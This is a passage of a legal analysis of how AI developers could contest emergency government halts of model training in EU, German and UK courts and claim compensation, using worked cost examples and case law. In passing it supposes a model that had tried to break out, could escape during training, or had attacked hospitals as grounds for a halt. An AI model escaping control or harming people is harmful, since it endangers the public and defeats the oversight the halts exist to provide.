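| Proportionality of the last 30 days | Closer | Evidence that it ignored a tested repair |

The group's best argument is about the legal basis. As in a dispute over Article 15, a simulated attack would not by itself prove that an emergency is about to occur, though the government might succeed if the model had already tried to break out. If the direction power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in force by then, the group could add that existing legislation made emergency regulations unnecessary.

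The group would probably lose a proportionality challenge to the first month of the halt if the institute's tests were sound. The aim is important, stopping the run removes the danger at this cluster, and officials need time to check whether isolation works. The €90 million cost would not outweigh a credible threat to the electricity supply. By 30 April, when the third set of regulations began, the group would have lost €180 million and the government would have had two months to examine the alternatives. Each renewal is a new decision, so the group should challenge the later regulations separately and send the government new test results before each renewal.

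A report by the group's own expert disagreeing about the level of risk would rarely overcome deference, because *Rehman* and *Begum* leave that judgment largely to ministers. The following evidence would be more persuasive:

- a finding by the AI Security Institute that the model was safe to train in isolation, or advice from its staff against a complete halt;
- results showing that a rival's model passed the same dangerous tests and that the government took no action;
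- an independent inspector's report that the cluster was physically disconnected and that nobody could copy the model out of it;
- internal documents showing that ministers never considered a milder measure.

The group may obtain some of these documents from the government, because public authorities in judicial review have a duty to explain their reasoning candidly and disclose relevant material. If the documents show that ministers chose a halt before the institute had reported, a judge could reject the decision without claiming to know more about AI than the ministers do.

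If the group wins, the court can quash the regulations, though it may suspend the quashing order to give the government time to respond. If Parliament had imposed the same halt by an Act, the group would get only a declaration and the cluster would stay idle. The group would have to seek compensation separately. In *Burmah Oil*, the owners of property destroyed in wartime won their compensation case, but Parliament reversed the result with a retrospective Act.

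## What a court victory changes, and how quickly

A court ruling against a 90-day halt will usually come after the halt has ended. It cannot give the developer back the lost time, but it can remove the basis for fines, support a claim for compensation and make it harder for the authority to repeat the order. A victory matters much more if the authority keeps renewing the halt. Even then, the authority can often correct its mistake and issue a new order, and the court may leave the unlawful one in force in the meantime.

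### When the EU courts annul an order

Under Article 264 TFEU, an act that the court annuls is void from the start, so if the court annulled order A, a fine for ignoring it would lose its basis. The annulment of a decision takes effect at once, even if the Commission appeals. If the General Court annuls a regulation, such as a Council pause on all large training runs, the annulment takes effect only once the deadline for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal.

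Article 264 also lets the court preserve some effects of an act it annuls. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting the fees that Meta and TikTok owed for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but the law required it to use a separate "delegated act". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the decisions keep their effects for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission can adopt the method properly. The judges found no error affecting the companies' duty to pay.

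A developer might win on a similar point by showing that the Commission could not use its implementing regulation to create a power to order interim measures. The Commission would then ask the court to keep the halt in force while the Commission found a proper legal basis for it. The developer would answer that the law clearly required Meta and TikTok to pay a fee, but the Commission may have no power to order this halt at all.

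The Commission could also cite the first *Kadi* judgment of 2008, in which the Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze partly because the EU had not heard the man concerned. The Court kept the freeze in place for up to three months, the same length as order A, because he might otherwise have moved his money before the EU could correct the procedure. A developer could similarly finish a training run before a corrected order arrived.

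### When the authority may try again

Article 266 TFEU requires the institution to comply with the judgment, including the reasons essential to it. It does not prohibit a new order. The institution can usually resume its procedure at the point where it made the mistake, so what it must do depends on why it lost:

- If it failed to hear the developer or give adequate reasons, it can correct this within weeks.
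- If it lacked evidence, it needs a new assessment that supports the halt.
- If it overlooked a milder measure, it must examine that measure and may have to adopt it.
- If it had no power to act, only another authority with the power, or the legislature, can impose the halt.

Kadi's case shows how little a purely procedural victory may achieve. The Commission sent him a summary of the reasons, considered his comments and froze his assets again in November 2008, before the three months were over. His challenge to the second freeze did not finally succeed until July 2013.

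In one American case, an agency reissued an order that a judge had blocked. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first ban.

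EU law gives a developer more protection, because the Commission may not repeat the defect the court identified. German law likewise prevents an authority from reissuing an annulled order on the same facts and law. But an AI authority can obtain new facts within days by running new tests on the model.

### Delayed and forward-looking quashing orders in Britain

English judges have more choice about what their rulings undo. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* lets them delay a quashing order or limit its effect on the past, and attach conditions to either.

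Section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* allows a judge to delay an order quashing the halt or to quash it only for the future. If the judge delays the order, the halt remains valid until the chosen date, when the quashing normally takes effect from the day the halt began. If the judge quashes the halt only for the future, the law treats its earlier operation as valid "for all purposes", as LexisNexis' *New quashing orders and abolition of Cart judicial reviews under JRCA 2022* (2023) explains. The developer could then restart its cluster but would struggle to claim anything for the weeks it had lost.

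Before using either power, the judge must consider the type of defect, the effect on good administration, the interests of people who would benefit from quashing and of those who relied on the measure, and any action the government promises. British emergency regulations last no more than 30 days, so a delay of a few weeks could keep them in force until they lapse. The developer should therefore ask for a condition that lets it continue the run in isolation during the delay.

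In a 2023 case about unaccompanied asylum-seeking children in Kent, the judge suspended a quashing order. Doughty Street Chambers' *Suspended quashing orders and rolling judicial review* describes how the court can also hold further hearings to monitor compliance. A judge could supervise the restart of a computing cluster in the same way.

The government can also ask the court to suspend a ruling while it appeals. In February 2026 the High Court found that banning the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation breached freedom of expression and assembly. The court quashed the ban but suspended that part of its order pending the appeal (*Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). On 15 June the Court of Appeal held that the ban was lawful and proportionate, according to Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal finds proscription of Palestine Action lawful*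 (2026). The ban stayed in force for the four months between the two judgments, which is longer than a 90-day halt would last.

### How long the courts take

A challenge to a halt order would fall under the General Court's "other direct actions", where judgments took 23.4 months on average in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). The average for all General Court cases was 16 months, according to the institution's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), but that includes trade mark disputes and cases dismissed without a full judgment. The same report gives an average of 16.7 months for cases at the Court of Justice, with 15.1 months for appeals and 16.9 for preliminary rulings.

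The EU General Court can decide an urgent case faster under its expedited procedure, which the developer must request when it sues. ByteDance did so on 16 November 2023, when it challenged its designation as a gatekeeper, and offered to drop some of its arguments if the court agreed. The court granted the request on 8 December, held a hearing on 29 April 2024 and ruled against ByteDance on 17 July, eight months after it sued.

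The court rarely agrees to expedite a case. Between 2021 and 2025 it received 103 requests and granted 11. A developer would improve its chances by limiting its case to a few legal points, such as a missed hearing or the exclusion of models in testing, but it would then have to leave out much of the technical dispute about whether the model is dangerous. Interim relief is even harder to get. The court granted one of the 39 applications it closed in 2025.

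The expedited procedure does not speed up an appeal. ByteDance appealed in September 2024, and its lawyers argued the case before 15 judges in May 2026 (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). In October an advocate general proposed dismissing the appeal (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). By then it had been pending for more than two years.

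Suppose the group in the worked example receives order A or B on 1 March 2027 and goes to court the same day. The dates for order A are based on the pace of Amazon's and ByteDance's cases and on the 2025 averages. The dates for order B assume a first ruling on the stay after three weeks and an appeal ruling five weeks later. The date of the final German judgment is based on the challenge to Saxony's restaurant closures, which ended 31 months after the closures began.

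| Stage | Order A (EU courts) | Order B (German courts) |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| First possible suspension | 23 March, after €66 million in losses | 22 March, after €63 million |
| Full interim ruling, or appeal on the stay | 21 May, after €243 million | 26 April, after €168 million |
| **The 90 days end** | **30 May, after €270 million** | **30 May, after €270 million** |
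| Expedited judgment | End of October 2027 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary judgment | February 2029 | Depends on the court |
| Final ruling on appeal | Summer 2030 | About October 2029 |

Only an interim ruling could shorten either halt.

### Orders that end before judgment

An applicant can continue a case in the EU courts after the order ends only if it still has something to gain from annulment. A developer could point to the risk of a similar order against its next model, a planned claim for damages, or harm to its reputation. In *Abdulrahim* (2013), the Court of Justice let a man continue to challenge his listing as an associate of al-Qaeda after the EU had removed him from the list, because an annulment could help clear his name.

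A recent ruling also helps developers, because it means an authority cannot count on avoiding judgment by lifting a halt shortly before the court rules. Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat, had challenged its designation as a very large online platform. The Commission later ended the designation, but in October 2026 the General Court found that Technius still had an interest in the case and that the court had to decide it, according to the summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

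German courts can declare an expired order unlawful if the claimant has a legitimate interest, such as a concrete risk that the order will be repeated. English judges are more willing to decline to rule on an expired order, as in *Dolan*.

### One halt or five in a row

A halt that the Commission renews four times lasts 450 days.

| | One 90-day halt | Renewed four times |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | 30 May 2027 | 24 May 2028 |
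| Cost to the group | €270 million | €1.35 billion |
| Share of annual turnover | 1.35% | 6.75% |
| Expedited judgment, end of October 2027 | Five months too late | Could save €618 million |
| Ordinary judgment, February 2029 | Too late | Too late |

The group would save that €618 million only if the judgment ended the order then in force. Each renewal is a new decision, and the group can add it to a pending case only until the hearing closes. If the case moved at the same pace as ByteDance's, the hearing would take place in mid-August 2027, before the third order started on 28 August. The October judgment could therefore annul the first two orders while the third continued.

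Article 266 helps fill this gap. In *Asteris* (1988), a case about aid for tomato processors, the Court of Justice held that an institution must also remove the same defect from later measures it has already adopted. The Commission would therefore have to lift the third order if it merely repeated the reasoning of the first, but the group would probably need a new lawsuit if the order relied on new tests.

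### What each mistake would cost

A judge asked to suspend a halt can err by lifting it or by leaving it in place, and which error is worse depends partly on how much risk the halt removes. After three weeks of order B, the rest of the halt would cost the group €207 million. Suppose the training run has a 1% chance of causing €50 billion in damage, and stopping it would remove only half that risk because rivals are training similar models. The halt would then prevent €250 million in expected damage, slightly more than it costs. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, it would prevent €100 million in expected damage, about half its cost.

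Courts don't decide cases this way, and nobody could supply such exact probabilities. But the example shows why evidence about rival models can matter as much as evidence about the halted one.

The two mistakes also differ in what a later judgment can repair. If the judge wrongly maintains the halt, the group loses time and money but can restart from its saved copy. A smaller company might not survive. Perez notes that two drilling companies went bankrupt after the American moratorium.

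If the judge wrongly suspends the halt and the training run needs only 60 more days, the model will be finished long before judgment, and no ruling can undo that. By contrast, the TikTok data transfers that an Irish judge allowed to continue could at least be stopped later.

However, a developer can finish training a model without releasing it. If the authority mainly fears what customers would do with the model, the judge could let the training run continue but forbid the model's release and require secure storage of the weights. That would preserve most of the authority's options until judgment, but it would not help if the model might escape during training or someone might steal the weights.

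### Who decides when training may resume

A developer that repairs its model during a halt needs to know what would be enough to end the order. None of the instruments in Perez's survey fully settles this. Article 93 of the AI Act, for example, sets no test for the return of a withdrawn model. The judge therefore has no specific standard to compare the repair with, which makes a refusal to lift the order difficult to review. The authority could also demand a further safeguard each time the developer met the last demand.

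Aviation regulators have a better way of ending a halt. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and set no date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020 with a directive listing the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. An airline could show that it had made the corrections, and a court could check this without deciding how safe an aircraft should be. By contrast, no published standard governed the decision to let Claude Fable 5 return to the market in July 2026.

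Perez proposes that emergency orders to interrupt AI systems expire quickly unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Under this proposal, each order would state its reasons and the conditions for resuming, and name who may certify that the developer has met them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require an answer within five days when a company requests reconsideration, but sets no time limit on shutdowns and no conditions for ending them.

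Under existing European law, the developer can challenge a refusal to lift the halt as a new decision. A failure to respond is harder to challenge because the developer must wait before suing. Article 265 TFEU gives the Commission two months to respond before the developer can sue for failure to act, and German law normally requires a three-month wait. Either delay would use up most or all of a 90-day halt, so renewing the request for interim relief is usually faster.

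The courts also differ in what they can order in their final judgments. The General Court can annul the Commission's refusal, but it cannot order the Commission to allow the model's return or set the conditions for it. A German court can order the authority to lift the halt if the law leaves the authority no other choice. Otherwise, it can require the authority to decide again in line with the court's reasoning.

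## Claiming compensation from the state

A developer that loses money during a halt can argue that the order was unlawful and sue for damages, or accept that the order was lawful and argue that it should not have to pay for protecting everyone else. Both claims usually fail. EU judges award damages only for serious breaches of the law and have so far refused to recognise a claim for lawful acts. Several national laws do compensate a company that bears a special burden. A halt of one laboratory fits those laws better than the pandemic closures did, unless the laboratory's own model was the danger.

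### Damages for an unlawful EU order

Article 340 TFEU requires the EU to compensate for damage its institutions cause. A developer has five years to sue in the General Court. It does not need to have the decision annulled first, but it cannot use a damages claim simply to undo a decision it failed to challenge in time.

The modern conditions come from the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Bergaderm and Goupil v Commission* (2000). Bergaderm sold a sun oil containing psoralens, plant substances that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. In 1995 the Commission set a very low limit for psoralens in sun products. Bergaderm went into liquidation, blamed the Commission and lost its claim. A claimant has to prove that:

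- the institution broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals;
- the breach was sufficiently serious;
- the breach directly caused the damage.

Most claims fail on the second condition. A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion", according to a case summary in the legal database Lexploria. If the institution had little or no discretion, a simple breach may be enough. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Holcim* (2007), a cement maker's claim against the EU for the cost of bank guarantees for a fine that the EU courts had annulled. According to Lexploria's summary of the judgment, it does not matter whether the act was general or individual. A developer therefore cannot ask for an easier test just because the Commission targeted it alone.

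Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission wide discretion, so a Commission that misreads the test results may lose the annulment case and still owe no compensation. In 1999, for example, the Commission blocked the travel company MyTravel's takeover of a rival, and the EU courts annulled that decision in 2002 because the economic analysis was poor. MyTravel then claimed about £518 million. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected the claim in 2008, holding that errors of assessment and a lack of relevant evidence do not by themselves amount to a manifest and grave breach.

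A developer that wins because the Commission had no power to act may also recover nothing. Artegodan, a German company, sold one of the appetite suppressants whose withdrawal the General Court annulled in 2002. According to Lexploria's summary, the judges applied the same test of manifest and grave disregard to its damages claim. Artegodan lost in 2010 and again on appeal in 2012, because the rules dividing powers between the Commission and the member states do not exist to protect companies, and because the questions were complex enough to excuse the Commission's misreading of the conditions for withdrawal. A developer that argues that the AI Act does not cover models in testing might likewise win annulment but not damages, unless it persuaded the judges that the research exclusion exists to protect developers.

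Breaches of procedural rights are an easier basis for a claim, because the Commission has little discretion over whether to respect those rights. But the developer must still show that the breach caused its loss. When the Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from taking over TNT, it relied on a version of an economic model that it had not shown to UPS. The General Court accepted in 2022 that this was a sufficiently serious breach. UPS still lost its claim for more than €1.7 billion, because it could not show that the takeover would otherwise have gone ahead.

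Suppose the Commission wrongly skipped the 10 working days for comments before issuing Order A. If a hearing would only have delayed the same 90-day withdrawal by two weeks, the mistake changed the dates of the group's loss but not its size. If the order had a fixed end date, a proper hearing would have spared the group 14 days of losses, or €42 million. The group could claim the whole €270 million only if the hearing would have persuaded the Commission not to order the withdrawal.

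Some claimants do win compensation. The Council froze the assets of Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company, without evidence for the Council's allegations against it. The EU courts found a sufficiently serious breach, because no institution has discretion to act without any evidence. They awarded the company €50,000 for harm to its reputation but nothing for lost business, which it had not adequately proved.

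*Mulder* (1992) would help a developer that had cooperated with the Commission. Dairy farmers had accepted an EU premium to stop selling milk for five years. New rules then based quotas on deliveries in a year when they had delivered none, which shut them out completely when they wanted to return. The Court of Justice ordered the EU to pay damages because the Council had ignored a clearly defined group without a good reason. A developer could make the same complaint if it voluntarily paused its model in a structured dialogue and was then shut out by a new rule admitting only models already on the market. The Court deducted what the farmers earned, or could have earned, from other work, so the developer would also have to show that it had put its idle computers to other uses where it could.

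### Suing a national authority

Member states are liable for breaches of EU law on similar conditions. In *Francovich* (1991), Italy had failed to create a fund for the unpaid wages of workers whose employers went bankrupt, although an EU directive required one. The Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for such failures.

*Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996) extended this to national legislation that breaches EU law. A French brewery had stopped exporting beer to Germany because its product did not meet the German purity rules, which the Court later found contrary to EU law. The Court applied the "sufficiently serious" test, which depends on how clear the broken rule was, how much discretion it left and whether the mistake was excusable. The German courts still rejected the brewery's claim because its loss came from the ban on additives, which was not a serious enough breach.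 The ban on using the name "Bier" was serious enough but had not caused the loss. In the parallel *Factortame* litigation, the United Kingdom eventually paid about £55 million to Spanish fishing companies it had excluded from its fishing register because of their nationality.

If a German authority merely carries out a binding Commission decision, the developer must claim against the EU. If order B falls outside EU law, *Francovich* does not apply and the developer must claim under national law.

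German law offers two routes to compensation. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution, the state pays full damages if an official is at fault for breaching a duty owed to the claimant. Lawmakers normally owe their duties only to the public at large, which helped to defeat pandemic claims, but an official who addresses an order to one company owes that company a duty. Alternatively, the developer can claim for unlawful interference with its property, which does not require proof of fault. The state then owes appropriate compensation, which may be less than the developer's full loss of profit. This claim does not cover harm caused by an unconstitutional statute.

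In both cases, the developer must first have used the available court remedies against the order. If it complied without challenging the order and claimed compensation later, it would probably get nothing.

In the United Kingdom, a court can award damages under section 8 of the Human Rights Act if a public authority has breached a Convention right. It can do so only if it considers damages necessary to give the claimant "just satisfaction", and it must take account of the principles the European Court of Human Rights applies. A developer normally has one year to claim, and cannot claim this way for a halt that an Act of Parliament required. English judges often treat a declaration that the authority broke the law as sufficient, but they are more willing to award money when the claimant can prove a financial loss.

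Two cases suggest how a developer's claim might go. In *Breyer* (2015), solar companies sued over a government proposal to cut subsidies early. The Court of Appeal treated the contracts they had signed as possessions, but not those they hoped to sign. Bank Mellat, which had overturned its exclusion from Britain's financial markets, sued the Treasury for more than £1 billion. The parties settled on confidential terms in 2019, so no judge decided how much a company wrongly singled out on security grounds can recover.

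### Lawful orders under EU law

Under current law, a developer cannot claim compensation from the EU for a lawful halt. The leading case arose from a dispute over banana imports. The EU kept an import regime that breached World Trade Organization rules, and the United States retaliated with high duties on unrelated European goods. Two Italian groups affected by the duties, FIAMM, which made batteries, and Fedon, which made spectacle cases, sought compensation from the EU because they had no part in the dispute.

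The lower EU court accepted in 2005 that the EU could be liable without having acted unlawfully. Arend (2009), in *EC Liability in the Absence of Unlawfulness*, called this a remarkable innovation because it opened all conduct of the EU institutions to compensation claims. However, the damage had to be unusual and special, and the two groups' damage was not unusual enough. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected the principle itself, finding that the lower court had "erred in law" by affirming such liability, according to its press release *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008).

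A developer could argue that the judgment does not cover its case, because the Court was dealing with legislation and with trade rules that companies cannot enforce in court, while order A is an individual decision. But the Court refused compensation to two companies with no part in the dispute, so it is unlikely to create a right to compensation for the company whose model caused the concern. The Court also said that legislation might be unlawful if it impaired the very substance of the right to property or the freedom to conduct a business, perhaps because it provided no compensation. A developer relying on that statement would be claiming for an unlawful act and would have to meet the *Bergaderm* conditions.

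EU law does not generally require compensation for health measures. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice found that EU law allowed authorities to order Scottish fish farms to destroy or slaughter diseased stock without compensating them. In *Pesce*, which concerned felled olive trees, it added that a right to compensation could exist even if the EU rules did not mention one. A developer might therefore have a better chance of compensation under national law, if a national authority had ordered the halt.

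### National rules for special burdens

Germany has the oldest of these rules. Breuer (2022) traces it to the Prussian legal code of 1794, which required the state to compensate people forced to sacrifice their particular rights for the common good. Today a claimant must show a "special sacrifice", meaning that a lawful measure caused a harm, usually an unforeseen one, beyond what an owner can reasonably be expected to bear. Under a related rule in police and public order laws, an authority that deliberately acts against someone who did not cause a danger normally owes that person compensation, but it owes nothing to the person who caused it.

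France compensates for harm caused by lawful acts on the principle that citizens should bear public burdens equally. In 1934 parliament banned cream substitutes to protect dairy farmers. La Fleurette, a dairy company, had to stop making Gradine, a product made from milk, groundnut oil and egg yolk that posed no danger to health. In 1938 the Conseil d'État ordered the state to pay, because nothing in the law showed that parliament had wanted one company to bear the cost of helping a whole industry. To qualify for compensation, the harm must be serious, special to the claimant or a small group, and beyond the ordinary risks of the business. Parliament can exclude compensation in the statute.

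The Netherlands has codified the principle in Article 4:126 of its General Administrative Law Act. Since January 2024, the article has required authorities to compensate harm they cause lawfully if it exceeds "normal societal risk" and affects one party disproportionately compared with others. In roadworks cases, Dutch courts have let authorities make businesses bear losses of several per cent of annual turnover. The group in the worked example would lose 1.35% of its turnover, which could be too little for its claim to succeed, although a Dutch subsidiary would ask the court to consider only its own turnover.

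The Dutch state can also avoid payment by giving businesses time. A 2012 law banned mink farming but let existing farms continue until 2024. In 2016 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that the state did not owe the farmers full compensation, since they had years to earn back their investments, time that an emergency halt does not give AI developers.

UK courts once recognised a similar right, but Parliament removed it. In 1942 British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords held in 1964, by three votes to two, that the Crown had acted lawfully but had to pay for property it destroyed under its prerogative powers, other than in actual fighting. The War Damage Act 1965 abolished such claims, including those already before the courts.

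The Act covers only war, so in theory the principle survives in other emergencies. But a modern government would rely on a statute such as the Civil Contingencies Act, which allows it to destroy property without compensation. The case also concerned destruction, so it would help a developer ordered to delete its weights more than one ordered to pause development.

| Country | What the developer must show | Main obstacle |
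|---|---|---|
| Germany | A special sacrifice, or an order against someone who did not cause the danger | Its own model may be the danger |
| France | Serious harm, special to it, beyond ordinary business risk | The statute may exclude payment |
| Netherlands | Disproportionate harm beyond normal societal risk | A large company can absorb more |
| United Kingdom | Property destroyed under prerogative powers outside wartime | Ministers would act under a statute |

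### What closed businesses recovered

The pandemic tested these principles on a large scale, and the top courts of Germany, Austria and Spain refused to order compensation for lawful closures.

The leading German judgment is the Bundesgerichtshof's *Entschädigungsansprüche Gewerbetreibender für Betriebsschließungen aufgrund von Infektionsschutzmaßnahmen zur Bekämpfung der COVID-19-Pandemie* (2022). The claimant ran a restaurant and hotel in Brandenburg, which he had to close to the public from 23 March to 7 April 2020. Nobody at the business had caught COVID-19. He received €60,000 in emergency aid and sued for €27,017 plus any further losses. German law compensates people who lose earnings because the authorities bar them from work as possible carriers of a disease, and he argued that a healthy restaurant owner should not be worse off than someone who brings the virus into a business.

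Germany's highest civil court rejected the claim for several reasons:

- The Infection Protection Act lists a few situations in which the state pays, and parliament meant the list to be complete. Judges may not add to it by using general police law or the special-sacrifice rule.
- The special-sacrifice rule suits individual cases. The court had applied it to roadworks and to orders against particular owners, but in 1987 it had refused to apply it to forests dying from air pollution across the country.
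- Payments on this scale would affect the whole budget, so parliament has to decide on them.
- Helping industries through a pandemic is a task for the welfare state, which can react flexibly with aid programmes.

In *Entschädigungsanspruch des Betreibers eines Frisörsalons gegen Bundesland wegen coronabedingter Betriebsunterbrechung* (2023), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected a Baden-Württemberg hairdresser's claim for €8,000 over a six-week pandemic closure. The court found the closure bearable, given the ordinary risks of running a business and the extraordinary effects of the pandemic on everyone else. It relied heavily on state aid. Baden-Württemberg had approved 245,000 emergency grants worth €2.1 billion. Her own €9,000 grant counted against her because it had kept her solvent, even though she had to pay it back.

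The court added, however, that a duty to compensate can arise if some people suffer significantly more than others who are also hard hit. In April 2024 it rejected a further claim, by companies in Bremen, and held that the design of the aid programmes respected equal treatment and property rights (Bundesgerichtshof (2024)).

Austria shows how easily a legislature can remove an existing right to compensation. Under the Epidemics Act of 1950, a business that the authorities closed could claim its lost earnings. In March 2020 parliament passed a law that removed this right for COVID-19 closures. Shop owners called this an unconstitutional special sacrifice. The Austrian Constitutional Court accepted in *G 202/2020-20, V 408/2020-20* (2020) that the ban on customers severely restricted property. But it did not require compensation, because the ban was part of a rescue package that included subsidies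 for short-time work, a €2 billion hardship fund and a crisis fund of up to €28 billion, and because the closures had affected almost all shops and services equally. Austria's Administrative Court followed this reasoning in November 2021, according to the ruling on gesetzefinden.at (2021).

Spain's Supreme Court had more than 7,000 claims waiting when it decided the first one, from a hospitality company, on 31 October 2023. Lozano Cutanda (2023), in *El Tribunal Supremo restringe la responsabilidad del Estado legislador por los daños*, explains that the company relied on Spain's law on states of emergency, which gives people a right to compensation for harm from emergency measures "in accordance with" the laws. The court read this phrase to mean that the ordinary rules apply, under which nobody can claim for harm that they have a legal duty to bear. It found that such a duty existed because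 the measures were general, necessary and proportionate. The Constitutional Court had declared part of the emergency decree unconstitutional but had also said that this alone could not support a compensation claim.

The court decided other cases the same way. The claimant in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1588/2023* (2023) sought lost profits after the government did not answer an initial request. The Majorca Daily Bulletin (2023) listed claims in the Balearic Islands that included €9 million for a private healthcare company and €9.5 million for a gym operator. According to the Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes' *Caso Prodisotel S.A.U. y otros 39 c. España* (2025), the Supreme Court told the Meliá hotel companies in April 2024 that society as a whole had to bear the government's decisions, and the companies' later complaint to Strasbourg also failed.

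Lozano Cutanda disputes that the Spanish measures were general. Hotels and restaurants had to close, while food shops, online teaching companies and makers of medical supplies carried on or even profited. She argues that the decrees in effect expropriated the closed businesses, so the court should have set compensation or asked the Constitutional Court whether the lack of it was lawful. She has a point, but a court could at least plausibly say that almost everyone suffered in spring 2020, which no court could say of an order that stopped one company's training run.

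### The nuclear exit

German energy companies received much more than the closed restaurants, though they had to litigate for years. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each nuclear power station could produce. In late 2010 parliament raised these limits, which would have kept the stations running for about 12 more years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the increase and set a final closing date for each station.

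Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the country's nuclear exit in December 2016. It found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property for a public purpose. It held that parliament could reassess a high-risk technology after Fukushima, even though German nuclear plants were no more dangerous than before. The state also owed no compensation for most of the extra electricity it had allowed the companies to generate under a 2010 law, since they had not earned that allowance through their own efforts.

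But the court required parliament to make good two kinds of loss. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use up all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them, while their competitors could. Companies had also invested in their power stations between October 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension. Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law failed in the same court in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion:

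| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Most of this money compensated the companies for electricity they could no longer produce, and a much smaller part covered wasted investment. The settlement also ended an investment arbitration that Vattenfall, a Swedish company, had brought against Germany.

The shutdown orders issued before parliament changed the law resemble order B more closely. Days after Fukushima, the authorities ordered the oldest nuclear power stations to shut down for three months. RWE challenged the order against its Biblis station, and the administrative courts held it unlawful, partly because the authority had not given the company a hearing. RWE claimed €235 million for the shutdown. E.ON and EnBW later claimed about €380 million and €260 million respectively, but regional courts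 dismissed both claims in 2016 because the companies had complied with the orders without challenging them at the time.

RWE's lawsuit automatically suspended the order, because the authority had not demanded immediate enforcement, but RWE kept the station off. The state could therefore argue that RWE had caused part of its own loss. The 2021 settlement ended the utilities' disputes over the exit, so a developer cannot cite a final award for the three months. The lesson for a developer is still to sue at once, and to restart if the law allows it or document exactly why it could not do so safely.

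### Which precedent fits one laboratory

Most of the reasons the restaurants lost would favour a halted laboratory. One company bears the whole burden, the order is an individual decision of the kind to which German courts have applied the special-sacrifice rule, and a single payment would not threaten the national budget. Order B also comes without aid. The developer would have a similar advantage in Spain, where the Constitutional Court defines expropriation as a "singular" deprivation of property or legitimate interests.

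A passage in the Brandenburg judgment also helps claimants. The Infection Protection Act compensates uninvolved owners for measures that prevent an outbreak but not for measures that fight one already under way. The Bundesgerichtshof explained that owners owe society less while an outbreak is only a possibility, so they have a stronger case for compensation. A halt based on a forecast is closer to prevention. But the passage is about one statute, and a court could apply it to AI only as a general idea.

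The main obstacle to compensation is that the developer may have caused the danger itself. If its model had attacked hospitals, no German court would treat the halt as a special sacrifice. *La Fleurette* would not help either, because Gradine, the product banned in that case, was harmless.

If the authority only suspected a danger, compensation may depend on what tests show during the halt. German courts have compensated people who looked like the source of a danger but turned out not to be, as long as they were not responsible for the false impression. A developer whose model passed every later test could rely on these rulings even if the halt was lawful when the authority ordered it. Its claim would be weaker if it had published an exaggerated warning about the model or withheld logs that would have cleared the model.

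The nuclear cases cover a different situation, in which the state encourages an investment and then makes it worthless. Suppose an authority approves a training run in writing, the group spends €50 million on equipment that only this run needs, and a new law bans the run four months later. The group could claim the wasted part of the €50 million. A 90-day pause would waste little, since the group could use the equipment afterwards. No European law guarantees an AI developer a fixed amount of computing, as the 2002 law guaranteed nuclear operators a fixed amount of electricity to generate.

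The emergency statute could override all of this. If it contains a complete list of compensated losses that leaves out losses from training halts, the Brandenburg judgment suggests that the group gets nothing for a lawful order. If the statute has no provision on compensation, the general rules remain available.

### How much of the €270 million

Suppose again that order B costs the group €90 million for the idle cluster and €180 million in delayed sales. The group can easily prove the first amount from invoices. The second depends on whether the delay shortens the period in which the model sells. If sales start and end three months later, the group loses little except time. But if a rival's better model will make it obsolete on the same date anyway, the group permanently loses three months of sales. Compensation for lawful measures under German police law normally covers only ordinary earnings,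 so it would probably exclude the expected profits of an unreleased model.

| Outcome in court | Realistic recovery |
|---|---|
| Order A was lawful | Nothing |
| Order A was unlawful because of a misjudged risk or a lack of power | Probably nothing |
| Order A clearly broke a fixed rule that protects the developer | The loss that this breach caused, up to €270 million |
| Order B was lawful and the model was dangerous | Nothing |
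| Order B was lawful but the model proved harmless | Up to about €90 million |
| Order B was unlawful and the group sued at once | €90 million plus any lost profit it can prove |

These figures are estimates, since no European court has decided such a claim. For order A, the most likely recovery is zero. For a lawful order B, if the group had a one-in-five chance of recovering €90 million, the claim's expected value would be €18 million before legal costs, or about 7% of the group's loss.

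A start-up would have a stronger argument that its burden was unbearable. The Bundesgerichtshof suggested that the constitution might require parliament to provide some payment for long measures that threaten a company's existence, but only enough to keep it in business. The money would have to arrive before the company failed, and the energy companies waited ten years for theirs.

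## Investment treaty claims by foreign developers

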